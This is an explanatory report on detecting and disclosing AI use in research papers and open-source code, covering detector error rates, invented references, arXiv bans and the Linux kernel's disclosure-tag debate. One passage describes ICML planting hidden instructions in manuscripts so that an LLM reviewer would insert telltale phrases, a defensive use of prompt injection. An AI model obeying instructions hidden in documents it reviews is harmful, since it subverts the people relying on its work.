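Invented references are nearly as strong a sign of AI use. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were to works that don't exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. People can make up references too, but the number rose sharply once LLMs became common. Tay, a university librarian, distinguishes invented references from two subtler errors that authors made long before ChatGPT, which are getting details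 wrong in the entry for a real paper and citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

Most papers contain no such trace. The Next Web reports on a *Lancet* study in which the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Even at the higher rate, an editor who relied on fabricated references alone would have had no reason to question the other 276 of every 277 papers.

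Other signs of AI use are weaker. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes nonexistent researchers who keep appearing in papers under names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Real people also have these names, so an editor has to check each one. Avi Staiman writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that editors told him they also notice frequent em-dashes and near-perfect English with little substance, but some people write this way without AI.

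A contributor who can't explain her own patch evidently doesn't understand it, but she may have copied it from another project rather than got it from an LLM. Someone who can explain every line may still have used AI to write all of it.

| Evidence | Does it show AI use? | Does it show carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| High detector score | Probably, but not what for | No |
| Leftover chatbot phrase | Almost certainly | Yes |
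| Invented reference | Probably | Yes |
| Wrong details in a real reference | No | Yes |
| Contributor can't explain the work | No | Usually |

### How often detectors are wrong about prose

A detector gives a text a score, and the user or the vendor picks a threshold above which the text counts as AI-generated. The detector produces a false positive when it flags human writing and a false negative when it misses AI writing.

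The leading commercial detectors do very well on clear-cut cases. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent LLMs, and neither made a mistake. With that sample size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The American Association for Cancer Research tested Pangram's detector on a much larger set of abstracts from before ChatGPT and found a false positive rate of 0.22%.

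Edited text is harder to judge. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had an LLM rewrite each abstract and also write a new one from the article. The table shows the share of abstracts that each detector flagged.

| Abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
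|---|---|---|
| Published 2013–15, so written by people | 0% | 0% |
| Published 2023–25, AI use unknown | 15% | 9% |
| 2013–15 abstract that an LLM rewrote | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–25 abstract that an LLM rewrote | 80% | 49% |
| New abstract that an LLM wrote from the article | 97% | 84–85% |

Karr and colleagues treat the rewrites as a stand-in for the light editing that many journals allow. But they asked the LLM to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar, so an author who used an LLM only to fix commas would probably face a lower risk.

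They also found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, and they attributed this partly to a bias against wordier fields. Real AI use probably explains much of the gap, because Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

How often a detector wrongly flags human writing depends on which results an editor counts as AI. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) applied it to university application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives for the "AI" label. Counting "Mixed" and low-confidence results as AI multiplied the false positive rate by about ten.

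Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI. An author who disputes a detector's result has little evidence to argue against. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector gives only a label and a number, while a plagiarism checker can show the copied source.

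### Second-language writers

Concern about bias against non-native English speakers goes back to a 2023 test of seven detectors, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. The detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of the essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time looked for predictable wording, and people tend to write more predictably in a second language.

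The choice of detector now seems to matter a lot. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% for a detector called Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest methods. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the manuscripts before professional editing and 32% afterwards, while the rate for another detector, MAGE, fell from 17% to 8%.

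The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so these figures don't measure bias directly. It also didn't include Pangram or GPTZero. One of its three authors works for the editing company, whose customers have reason to worry about detectors.

The language matters too. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably on average than native speakers, the opposite of the result for English. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, has reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers of English only in texts of under 300 words. The difference would therefore matter more when an editor checks only the abstract than when an editor checks the full paper. The abstracts and rewrites in Karr and colleagues' study averaged 180 words.

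None of this shows how often the best commercial detectors now wrongly flag research papers by second-language authors. A publisher could find out by running a detector on archived submissions from before ChatGPT and comparing the results by country. There is also anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but this method wouldn't measure how often that happens, because journals don't record who is autistic.

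### Detectors for code

Code gives a detector less to work with, because the programming language and the project's conventions dictate much of it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector that works as follows:

1. They trained one version of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human-written files.
2. For each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in a new file, they compute log *p*(AI) − log *p*(human), where each *p* is the probability that one of the two versions gives to that token. A positive result means the token is more typical of AI code.
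3. They combine these values across blocks of lines and then across the file, and flag the file if the total is high enough.

The new detector caught 48% of the files that contained AI code when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human-written files. The best earlier detector tested caught 36%. The new detector flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from projects created before 2022.

The detector struggled with files that people and AI had written together, which is how many programmers now work. On an outside collection in which AI had written about a fifth of the typical file, the best version caught only 19% of the files with AI code. The detector also flagged 17% of human-written lines, so using it to identify particular lines as AI-written is risky.

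Detectors can fail completely on unfamiliar code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Python, Java and C++ solutions to programming exercises, then tested them on other languages and on real software. Every detector scored worse than random guessing. All of them wrongly flagged some of the same human-written samples, and the researchers read these and found nothing that looked like an LLM's work.

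The maintainers of the game engine Defold discussed an AI policy in *AI generated code in the Defold Game Engine codebase*. Outside contributors already had to sign an agreement that their work was original, but the maintainers didn't know how they would tell if it wasn't. They also had no way of knowing whether the many other projects Defold relies on contained AI code.

### From a score to an accusation

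Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 200 of them written with AI assistance. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which gives 180 correct flags and 8 false ones. If the editor acted on every flag, about 4% of her accusations would be wrong. If the detector wrongly flags 5% instead, 40 accusations would be false, or 18% of all accusations. In both cases, the detector misses 20 of the AI-assisted papers.

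If a share *a* of authors used AI, and the detector flags a share *t* of them and a share *f* of the others, the share of accusations that are wrong is (1 − *a*)*f* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*). The last row of the table uses the rate at which Xu and colleagues' detector caught AI code.

| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
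| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| Catches 48%, wrongly flags 1% | 96 | 8 | 8% |

These figures get worse as AI use gets rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 authors had used it, the first detector would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written files and its errors are independent, a programmer who writes a ten-file patch by hand has almost a 10% chance of having at least one file flagged.

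AI use is now common in research, so false flags of this kind should be a small share of the total. The larger problem for most journals is that a correctly flagged author may not have broken any rule. Suppose that 100 of the 180 correctly flagged authors had only polished their prose, which the journal allows without disclosure, and another 20 had declared their AI use, leaving 60 who broke the rule. An editor who punished all 188 authors flagged by the better detector would wrongly punish about two-thirds of them.

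ACM asks authors to disclose AI use in the research but not in the writing, so detecting AI-written prose can't establish a breach of its policy.

An editor can still use a score as a reason to ask questions. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any declaration and the author's explanation. An honest author can usually supply some of these, although asking all 188 for their drafts would have been a lot of work for a journal.

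### Retractions and rejections

Publishers have retracted papers for undeclared AI use, usually after a reader spotted an obvious sign of it. In 2023, a reader found the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, in an article in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*. The authors admitted that they had used ChatGPT to help draft it. IOP Publishing retracted the article because the authors hadn't declared this when they submitted it.

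Alex Glynn keeps a public collection, Academ-AI, of published papers that appear to contain undeclared AI text. When he analysed the first 500 cases in 2024, publishers had corrected very few of them, and the corrections were often inadequate. He told Bradford that publishers could be quicker to retract papers with clearly improper AI use.

Conferences can act faster, because they decide on thousands of papers at once and can desk-reject a paper, or turn it down without a full review. The machine-learning conference ICLR warned authors before its 2026 meeting that it might desk-reject papers with undisclosed LLM use. In the best-known mass rejection, in March 2026, ICML, another machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers because an author of each had used an LLM to review other people's work after agreeing not to. The organisers detected this by hiding instructions in the manuscripts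 that caused an LLM to put particular phrases in its review.

Unlike an editor with a detector score, ICML therefore had evidence that hardly ever arises by accident and an explicit promise that the reviewer had broken.

### arXiv's one-year suspension

arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review, clarified its penalties in May 2026. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave invented references and leftover chatbot comments as examples. He reasoned that if the authors hadn't checked, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

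Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). He said authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

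arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and discipline whoever posted it, but may suspend that person too.

arXiv penalises errors that anyone can verify, rather than undeclared AI use, so it doesn't have to prove how an author worked. An author who leaves three invented papers in her bibliography risks a ban even if she declared that ChatGPT compiled it. She doesn't risk one for secretly having ChatGPT draft the whole text if she checks every line.

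Even this may be hard to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that arXiv probably receives thousands of papers with invented references every year, and that staff must judge each case and answer appeals. He argued that authors have little reason to check their references if staff pursue only a few cases. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more positive about the ban because the field has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". She expects it to hit mainly paper mills, which sell fake research.

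Since then, arXiv has also begun to limit how many papers people can submit, as Gault (2026) reported in October. The limit applies to careful authors too and is not a penalty. Submissions had doubled in two years, and the moderators were struggling to keep up.

### Closed pull requests and the GZDoom split

A maintainer needs much less evidence than a journal does to act on suspected AI use. She can close a pull request because she doesn't have time for it, and the contributor has no right of appeal. She can also ban people who send bad AI work, as Ghostty's maintainers do. If a maintainer closes a good human-written patch by mistake, its author loses some work but has no retraction attached to her name.

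These sanctions don't work against a project's leader. Christoph Oelckers led GZDoom, a modern version of the software behind the 1993 game *Doom*. According to The A.V. Club's *Developers of Popular Doom Fan Port Go Seperate Ways*, he added untested AI-generated code without consulting the rest of the team, who already found him difficult to work with. They couldn't overrule him, but the licence allowed them to copy the code and continue without him as UZDoom. Doom Wiki dates UZDoom's first full release to 28 November 2025.

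TechSpot's *GZDoom developers split from creator amid AI controversy, launch new fork UZDoom* reports that the developers also thought the AI code probably violated the project's GPL licence, since AI output can't have copyright. This argument is weak because GPL software can include public-domain code. They would have had a better argument if the code had been copied from somebody else's program. Such copying could also have caused trouble for commercial games built on GZDoom, such as *Selaco*.

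A disclosure rule would have given the team something specific to cite against Oelckers, but no power to remove him. A declaration might have prompted someone to test the code. The dispute was at least as much about his adding code without consulting anyone, which would have annoyed the team even if he had written it himself.

### Whether an unenforceable rule is worth having

Critics of disclosure rules argue that an unenforceable rule is worse than none, because honest people accept extra scrutiny, dishonest people avoid it, and everyone learns not to take the project's rules seriously. Staiman reports that some authors leave out declarations because they know publishers don't check carefully. He also advises publishers not to buy AI detectors because he considers them unreliable and likely to suggest that AI help with writing is forbidden. His author-services company gives him a commercial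 interest here, but his point about permitted use is sound. Some kernel maintainers also cited enforcement when debating their own rule.

Supporters reply that most rules of conduct depend on people who would follow them even if nobody checked. Newcomers also learn from a rule what the community expects. Within weeks of Ghostty introducing its rule, about half of its pull requests included a declaration, even though nobody could check the other half. In journals, however, most authors who use AI apparently don't declare it, so a written rule isn't enough to create a norm.

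The stronger reply is that a rule settles what happens when undeclared AI use is discovered some other way. Because IOP Publishing had a rule, it only had to prove that the *Physica Scripta* authors had used ChatGPT without declaring it, not that their results were wrong. Otherwise, they could have said that nobody had asked. The same applies if a co-author complains, or if a contributor mentions months later that an agent wrote her patch.

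Punishing undeclared AI use works only if the rule is clear. A direct question about AI translation leaves little room for excuses, but a programmer who kept quiet under a rule about "substantial" use can say that she didn't think hers was substantial, and nobody can show that she is lying. Punishment also does little to deter careful people, because others are unlikely to discover their AI use. A project would need better evidence than it has now for disclosure to protect it against deliberate concealment.

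### Conflicts of interest

Glynn compares undeclared AI use to an undeclared conflict of interest, such as a drug company's payments to a doctor who is testing its product. Medical journals also rely on authors to report their conflicts of interest, and some authors don't. José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, resigned in 2018, within days of a report by *The New York Times* and ProPublica that he had failed to disclose millions of dollars in industry payments in dozens of articles.

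The case supports both sides. The rule didn't make Baselga declare the payments, and journalists had to expose him. But because the rule existed, he lost his job without anyone having to show that the money had biased his research. Other prominent doctors then had reason to check their own declarations.

The journalists could make their case because they could compare his declarations with public records of company payments to doctors. US law requires drug and device companies to report these payments, and the government has published them in a searchable database since 2014. Researchers who compare the database with published papers have repeatedly found payments that authors didn't declare.

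AI use leaves no comparable public record. Chatbot companies may keep logs of users' prompts, but editors can't search them, and few authors would want editors to have access. In software, the nearest equivalent is a line that some coding tools automatically add to a commit to record their use, but the contributor can usually turn this off.

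## How the Linux kernel adopted a disclosure rule and moved to drop it

Linus Torvalds merged the Linux kernel's disclosure rule on 10 February 2026. Developers who used AI on a patch were supposed to add an "Assisted-by:" trailer naming the tool and the model. In August, maintainers shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM", and on 9 October Sasha Levin, who had drafted the rule, proposed removing it. Maintainers still wanted to know how people had used AI on a patch, but no longer wanted this in the kernel's permanent history.

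### From one patch to a summit

Levin, who helps maintain the kernel's stable releases, told a conference audience in June 2025 that an LLM had written one of his merged patches. He had reviewed and tested the code, but the maintainer who accepted it hadn't known that an LLM had written it. Some developers criticised Levin for not disclosing this, though no rule had required him to.

In July, David Alan Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by:" line, and Levin proposed instructions for coding assistants that also included a label. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that Kees Cook opposed any ban on AI code as "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable".

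Konstantin Ryabitsev didn't mind disclosure but thought a commit trailer was the wrong place for it. In his reply to Gilbert, he suggested the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches to reviewers. In his joke example, "InsensitiveClod o4 Hokus" had partially generated the series, and a person had heavily modified it where the AI "went completely off the deep end". A reviewer would learn more from that description than from a label. He was also open to a standard footer that people could search for in the mailing-list archives. Fifteen months later, maintainers settled on the cover letter too.

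According to Brown, Torvalds wrote in November 2025 that the documented rule shouldn't "treat AI as anything special" and should just be about tooling. He accepted that AI could make the results "potentially much more subtle" but didn't think the issue was new.

Levin pressed for a written consensus in December at the Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) summarises the outcome: a human must be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and developers should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it.

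Lorenzo Stoakes, who was then reviewing a growing number of memory-management patches, had instead wanted the summit to discuss letting maintainers dismiss AI slop quickly. He recalled the following July that he had submitted the topic without success. When he raised slop again in January 2026, Torvalds answered that people who send it would never label it, so the documentation could only be for good actors.

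Torvalds was right about the people he had in mind, but he left out contributors who would have followed the rule if they had known about it. By July there seemed to be many of them.

### The text in Linux 7.0

Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, first tried to add 33 lines to the kernel's README file, where coding assistants could "easily parse these instructions". Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and edits LWN, suggested a separate document. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, moved the rule there and left a notice in the README for any "LLM or AI-powered coding assistant", which "MUST read and follow" the new document. This was sensible because a tool that follows the instructions can add the label itself, so the programmer doesn't have to remember.

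The Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* shows that Torvalds merged the document on 10 February 2026 with other documentation changes for Linux 7.0. Many press reports date the rule to April, when that version came out.

Besides barring AI agents from signing off and holding the human submitter responsible, the Linux kernel documentation had a passage on attribution that set out the label, which kernel developers call a tag:

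```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The first line is the format and the second is the documentation's example. Developers could list analysis tools such as Coccinelle and sparse, but weren't supposed to list basic tools such as editors and compilers.

The only reason given for the tag was that it "helps track the evolving role of AI in the development process". Reviewers, copyright and security weren't mentioned, so developers who defended the tag in July had to supply those reasons themselves, and they didn't all give the same one.

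The original text said that contributions "should" include the tag. In a later patch, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*, put a firmer version in the kernel's guide to submitting patches. Anyone who had used "any sort of advanced coding tool" needed to acknowledge it, and failure to do so "may impede the acceptance of your work". He didn't define "advanced", and the softer wording stayed in the original document.

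The kernel's checkpatch script, which developers run to find mistakes in a patch before they send it, didn't yet support the new tag. Two developers wrote a fix, which they labelled as made with Claude. Corbet wanted to merge it quickly because people were running into the problem and "we *do* want people using that tag".

### Advertising and tag stripping

Less than five months after the rule took effect, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, asked why the kernel needed to know which coding assistants contributors used. He complained that the project's history had become "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies and their proprietary models. He preferred to drop disclosure altogether because, he said, few people outside the core developers bothered with it. As a compromise, he proposed "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to look carefully.

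Brauner has a point about advertising, since a product's name in thousands of permanent Linux commits is an endorsement that no company could buy. Kubernetes had banned AI trailers partly for this reason. But the objection applies only to product names, and a generic tag such as "Assisted-by: LLM" would meet it.

Theodore Tso, a longtime file-system developer, also pointed out that some developers might be unable to name their tools because they were using unreleased products whose names weren't public.

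Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the kernel's networking code, had already acted on the same complaint. He had set up a filter that automatically deleted the tags from patches as he applied them, so that "at least the net/ history should be ads-free". A contributor to the networking code who followed the rule would therefore have ended up with a commit that looked as if she had ignored it.

His stronger objection was that inexperienced developers who trust whatever the LLM gives them tended not to add the tag, "either because they are ashamed or because they want full credit", even though their patches most need a warning. He thought this made the tag useless. He would rather have contributors explain in plain English how they found a bug, whether they had triggered it and what it did to users, and he wondered whether inventing tags distracted people from that.

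Kicinski's account is one maintainer's impression. Even if he was right, the tag may still have been useful, because when a patch did carry it, the reviewer had information they would otherwise have had to ask for.

On 2 July, Jeff Layton, another file-system developer, proposed deleting the requirement. He said that people followed it unevenly, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody was clear why the kernel was collecting the information. The day before, Layton had warned in the thread Brauner started that collecting data for "nebulous purposes" usually turns out badly. Developers could bring the tag back if they later found a definite purpose for it.

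By then Corbet had recalled that the tag was meant to help trace a model's code after a copyright ruling or a security problem. Even he wasn't sure how valuable those uses were, so Layton's third objection was fair. But tags can't be added to old commits later. If a copyright ruling came in 2028, a rule adopted that year wouldn't help anyone find a model's code from 2026.

### What reviewers wanted from it

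Greg Kroah-Hartman, a top kernel developer who maintains the stable releases with Levin, wanted to keep the rule. He had no interest in statistics or product names and was happy for people to make up a name. He used the tag only to decide "how do I review this patch". If he suspected someone had left it out, he could ask, and if they lied, "well, that's on them".

Laurent Pinchart read declarations for much the same reason, and also to decide how soon to look at a patch. He didn't need a tag for that, and had asked in an earlier message for the information to go in the cover letter or below the "---" line, neither of which ends up in Git's history. In an emailed patch, that line separates the permanent commit message from notes to reviewers, which Git discards when the maintainer applies the patch. Developers who send a single patch usually don't write a cover letter, so they would put the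 declaration in those notes.

David Hildenbrand, who works on memory management, thought the most useful thing to know was how a contributor had used an LLM, which the tag didn't show. When the tag was missing, he was "clueless *if and how*" the contributor had used one.

Brauner asked why disclosures that were useful mostly during review had to end up in the Git logs, which are permanent. In the thread about Layton's patch, one developer suggested that a cover letter would satisfy everybody and leave room for nuance. Another, quoted by Burkov, preferred a standard tag because people can spot and search for one immediately, but "vague paragraphs not so much".

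Both were right, one about people who review patches and the other about scripts that sort a maintainer's inbox. Reviewers read the cover letter anyway. Scripts need a fixed label, but they could find it as easily in a cover letter as in a commit message, which is roughly what Ryabitsev had suggested with his footer.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

About 5% of commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2 carried the tags, which Corbet took as a sign that some people were complying. But he called a rule that everybody ignores "less than useful" and wanted the project either to enforce it seriously or to drop it.

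Corbet also attributed much of the non-compliance to contributors not knowing about the rule. When he asked people who had sent documentation patches about the source of their work, they tended to "come clean, apologize, and add the tags going forward". This is the most encouraging evidence in the dispute, because it suggests that one polite email could persuade a contributor to disclose. But it comes from contributors who answered honestly, and Corbet had no way to count those who didn't.

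Vlastimil Babka, another memory-management developer, thought he had met contributors who hid their use of LLMs. A contributor could deny using one even if the patch was full of signs of it, and nobody could prove otherwise. In his view, honest contributors then faced a penalty that dishonest ones avoided, "so obviously they won't" disclose. He wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers give low priority to anything they perceived as slop, without worrying about being called irresponsible.

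Pinchart answered that concealment also carries a penalty, because kernel development depends on trust. Maintainers will ask more of a developer who has deceived them, or reject that developer's patches outright. He hoped that most people who knew about the rule would follow it. With some sarcasm, he added that if LLMs made developers as productive as their supporters claimed, a small penalty in review couldn't hurt them much.

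Stoakes had tried this. He had seen what he considered overwhelming evidence of AI slop and told the contributor that they had lost his trust and would have to rebuild it. Other developers disagreed with him, which led to "a very long and draining discussion". So the rule hadn't given him enough backing to act, even when he felt sure. Stoakes expected that newcomers would start with no trust and have to earn it, which he disliked but thought unavoidable.

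Defenders of the rule had a decent answer to the general complaint that people broke it. Stoakes said that no kernel rule was universally followed, and asked whether the kernel should drop them all. Tso compared the tag to a tax return. Some people lie on theirs, but governments still ask everyone to fill one in, and Al Capone finally went to prison for tax evasion. Jori Koolstra replied that critics of the tag weren't expecting everybody to follow the rules.

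The tax comparison is weaker than it looks. Prosecutors could use Capone's spending to show that he had undeclared income, but a kernel maintainer rarely has similar evidence. The comparison better fits the milder cases that Corbet described, in which a written requirement gives a maintainer a reason to ask and the contributor a reason to answer.

Hildenbrand, too, thought enforcement was impossible. Hildenbrand believed the kernel needed either a very simple rule for everyone or no tag at all, and that the details could be left to each subsystem, a part of the kernel with its own maintainers. Brauner suggested that the memory-management developers write down their requirements for LLM patches in their own document. He didn't want to have to enforce such requirements in his own subsystem.

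### "Assisted-by: LLM"

By 7 July, Brauner thought everyone agreed on at least his shorter tag, and he suggested merging it and leaving how to describe the LLM's role for a separate patch. On 22 July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, was still nervous about applying the change, writing that he didn't think it was his role to set such policy. The rule had come out of the Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect to represent them at the Linux Foundation, and he asked whether the board approved. He also asked whether the change would be enough to stop the stripping of tags.

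Ryabitsev replied with a version that dealt with Hildenbrand's complaint. He had set up his coding agent to add the kind of help in brackets, which took only a few lines in the agent's instruction file. He didn't ask Corbet to add this to the patch, and Corbet left it out.

An LLM outlined the design and generated the tests for the programmer's 300-line patch. The table shows how she would have declared that help at each stage. The tool and model are the same as in her earlier trailer.

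| Version | Her declaration |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Assisted-by: Cursor:GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | Assisted-by: LLM |
| Ryabitsev's suggestion | Assisted-by: LLM [design, tests] |
| Cover letter or note to reviewers | An LLM outlined the design and generated the tests. |

Torvalds merged the shorter tag on 20 August for Linux 7.3. In the kernel's change history, Corbet describes it as a "(hopefully) consensus change". Removing the model's name dealt with the advertising and the unreleased product names, but the tag could no longer serve either purpose Corbet had recalled, because both depended on that name.

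Ryabitsev's format would have taken no more effort and given reviewers information they wanted. Deferring it was a reasonable way to get a contested patch merged, but there turned out to be very little time to add it later.

### The October proposal

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the figures behind Levin's proposal of 9 October. As of its seventh test version, Linux 7.3 contained 18,533 changes, not counting merges. About 10% carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others left the tag out on purpose.

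The tagged share had roughly doubled since the first test version of 7.2. The shorter tag probably explains little of this, because Torvalds merged it during the short period when maintainers send him most of a release's changes, and they had collected most of those changes earlier. More people may have learned about the rule from the July argument. Or developers may have used more AI, in which case the share of AI users who complied need not have risen.

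Kicinski's notes on the networking changes in 7.3 give a rough idea of that share. He guessed that between a third and a half of the 648 patches he and a colleague had merged for new development looked like low-priority, AI-driven fixes and cleanups. If AI use was as common in the rest of the kernel, where 10% of changes were tagged, then 20% to 30% of the AI-assisted changes were labelled. Networking may not be typical, and Kicinski was judging by appearance, but this rate is still far higher than at most journals.

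His filter can't account for much of the shortfall. Even if half of those 648 patches had arrived with a tag and he had removed every one, putting them back would raise the figure for the whole kernel from 10% to just under 12%.

Levin's patch would remove the requirement from the documentation and from checkpatch. Kroah-Hartman, who had written in July that the tag "needs to stay please", now supported removing it. This was a smaller change of position if he expected to get the same information from the cover letter.

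Developers had agreed to this at that year's summit. In the passages that LPAR quotes, LWN reported that the requirement would be dropped but that "maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created". Developers agreed that this information didn't need to be in the changelog, the permanent message stored with each change, and one suggestion was to put it in the cover letter.

Pinchart objected to Levin's patch on the mailing list, arguing that developers still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people chose to ignore them. Torvalds replied that he didn't understand "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'". He sarcastically suggested that the kernel should also forbid compilers and make everyone write assembly code to prove that they understood their programs. He cared that developers did their best and knew what they were doing, whichever tools they used.

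This is a good argument against a ban, but a disclosure rule lets contributors use AI for anything as long as they mention it. Torvalds's earlier objection, that a rule should cover tools in general, is more relevant to the tag. He had also become a heavy user of AI. By September 2026 he was discussing his use of LLMs on sparse, a code checker he hadn't really worked on for twenty years.

### Whether the rule has gone

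Some headlines announced the change prematurely. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) treated the decision as made, though it described the change only as "certain to proceed". Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), went further and presented the change as already in effect. But on 16 October, Linuxiac reported that Levin's patch had support from several prominent maintainers and had still not been merged. The next regular opportunity to merge it was the first test version of Linux 7.4, which dates to about 1 November according to the Linux kernel's history. It is unclear whether that version included the patch.

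Slashdot's headline would be misleading even after a merge, because the kernel has a second document on disclosure. Its guidelines on tool-generated content cover any tool that produces part of a contribution, whether an LLM or an older program such as Coccinelle. Spelling fixes, simple completions and reformatting are exempt. If a tool created a meaningful amount of the work, the contributor should identify the tool, its input and the parts it affected in the cover letter and changelog. Maintainers can then treat the patch like any other, review it more strictly, postpone it or reject it.

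Pinchart had pointed out in July that these guidelines would still include a clear request for disclosure if the tag were dropped, and wanted the documentation on AI assistants to refer to them. Layton, whose patch would have deleted the whole passage on attribution, called this a "fair point" and proposed a sentence linking to the guidelines. Levin's October patch leaves the guidelines unchanged.

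Removing the tag would therefore bring the written rules closer to what Torvalds asked for in November 2025. The kernel would have one disclosure request for all tools and no special label for AI. The request is more demanding than the tag because contributors have to describe what the tool did. It still mentions changelogs, which is a little more than summit participants thought necessary.

### Which purposes the tag served

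People had wanted at least five different things from two or three words at the end of a commit message.

| Purpose | Tag with model name | "Assisted-by: LLM" | Cover letter or note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one model's code later | For tagged changes only | No | Only by searching old emails |
| Count AI-assisted changes | Too low | Too low | Harder still |
| Warn the reviewer | If declared | If declared | If declared |
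| Explain how AI was used | No | No | If the contributor explains |
| Give a maintainer grounds to ask | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the general guidelines |

The tag was most useful during review. Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart both used the information, and Corbet could cite the rule when he asked a contributor where a patch came from. Neither use required keeping the tag after the patch was merged.

The tag worked poorly as a permanent record. With tags on 10% of changes, most AI-assisted code was probably unlabelled, so later readers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag. For the first few months, developers could at least have searched the labelled commits for one model's typical mistakes, but from August that was no longer possible. By October, the permanent part of the rule served only to count AI-assisted changes, and it did so inaccurately.

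Given that, moving the declaration to the cover letter was sensible, and the kernel had already lost most of what the move gives up when it dropped model names in August. The public mailing-list archives keep cover letters and notes to reviewers, so a later investigator could still consult them. But she would have to find the original email for each commit, and the contributor may not have named the model in it.

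The move doesn't help with compliance, because a contributor who hid her AI use when writing the commit message can also hide it when writing the cover letter. Contributors who hadn't heard of the rule, like the people Corbet wrote to, may be a larger group than those who hide their AI use. Levin's patch would leave the request for disclosure in a less prominent document than the guide to submitting patches, where the warning about acceptance had been. Without a clear link from that guide, even fewer newcomers will know that maintainers want to be told.

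## Rules that do without disclosure

The kernel would still ask contributors for a declaration even if they made it in the cover letter, but other projects ask for none. Some let contributors leave AI use unmentioned, some question them about their code, and some ban AI altogether. Conferences have begun to limit how much each author can submit. Under most of these rules, reviewers still have to trust the contributor.

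### Waivers

Cypress, a tool for testing websites, adopted its rule after a user asked for one. In *Provide instructions for external contributors using AI*, MikeMcC399 asked whether contributors had to declare AI use, and whether those who used it had to declare that they understood the code. Cypress's contribution guide now reads, "We do not restrict or require disclosure of AI usage", though contributors remain responsible for everything they submit. Even an explicit waiver is better for careful contributors than no rule, because they no longer have to guess whether to mention their tools.

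Hora and Robbes found four waivers, which differ in what they waive. ClickHouse's maintainers compare AI to a keyboard. Goose is an AI agent, and its maintainers write that "it would be odd if you had not" used AI to work on one. ZeroClaw's maintainers say only that they don't require "an AI-vs-human line ratio", which leaves open whether contributors should mention AI at all.

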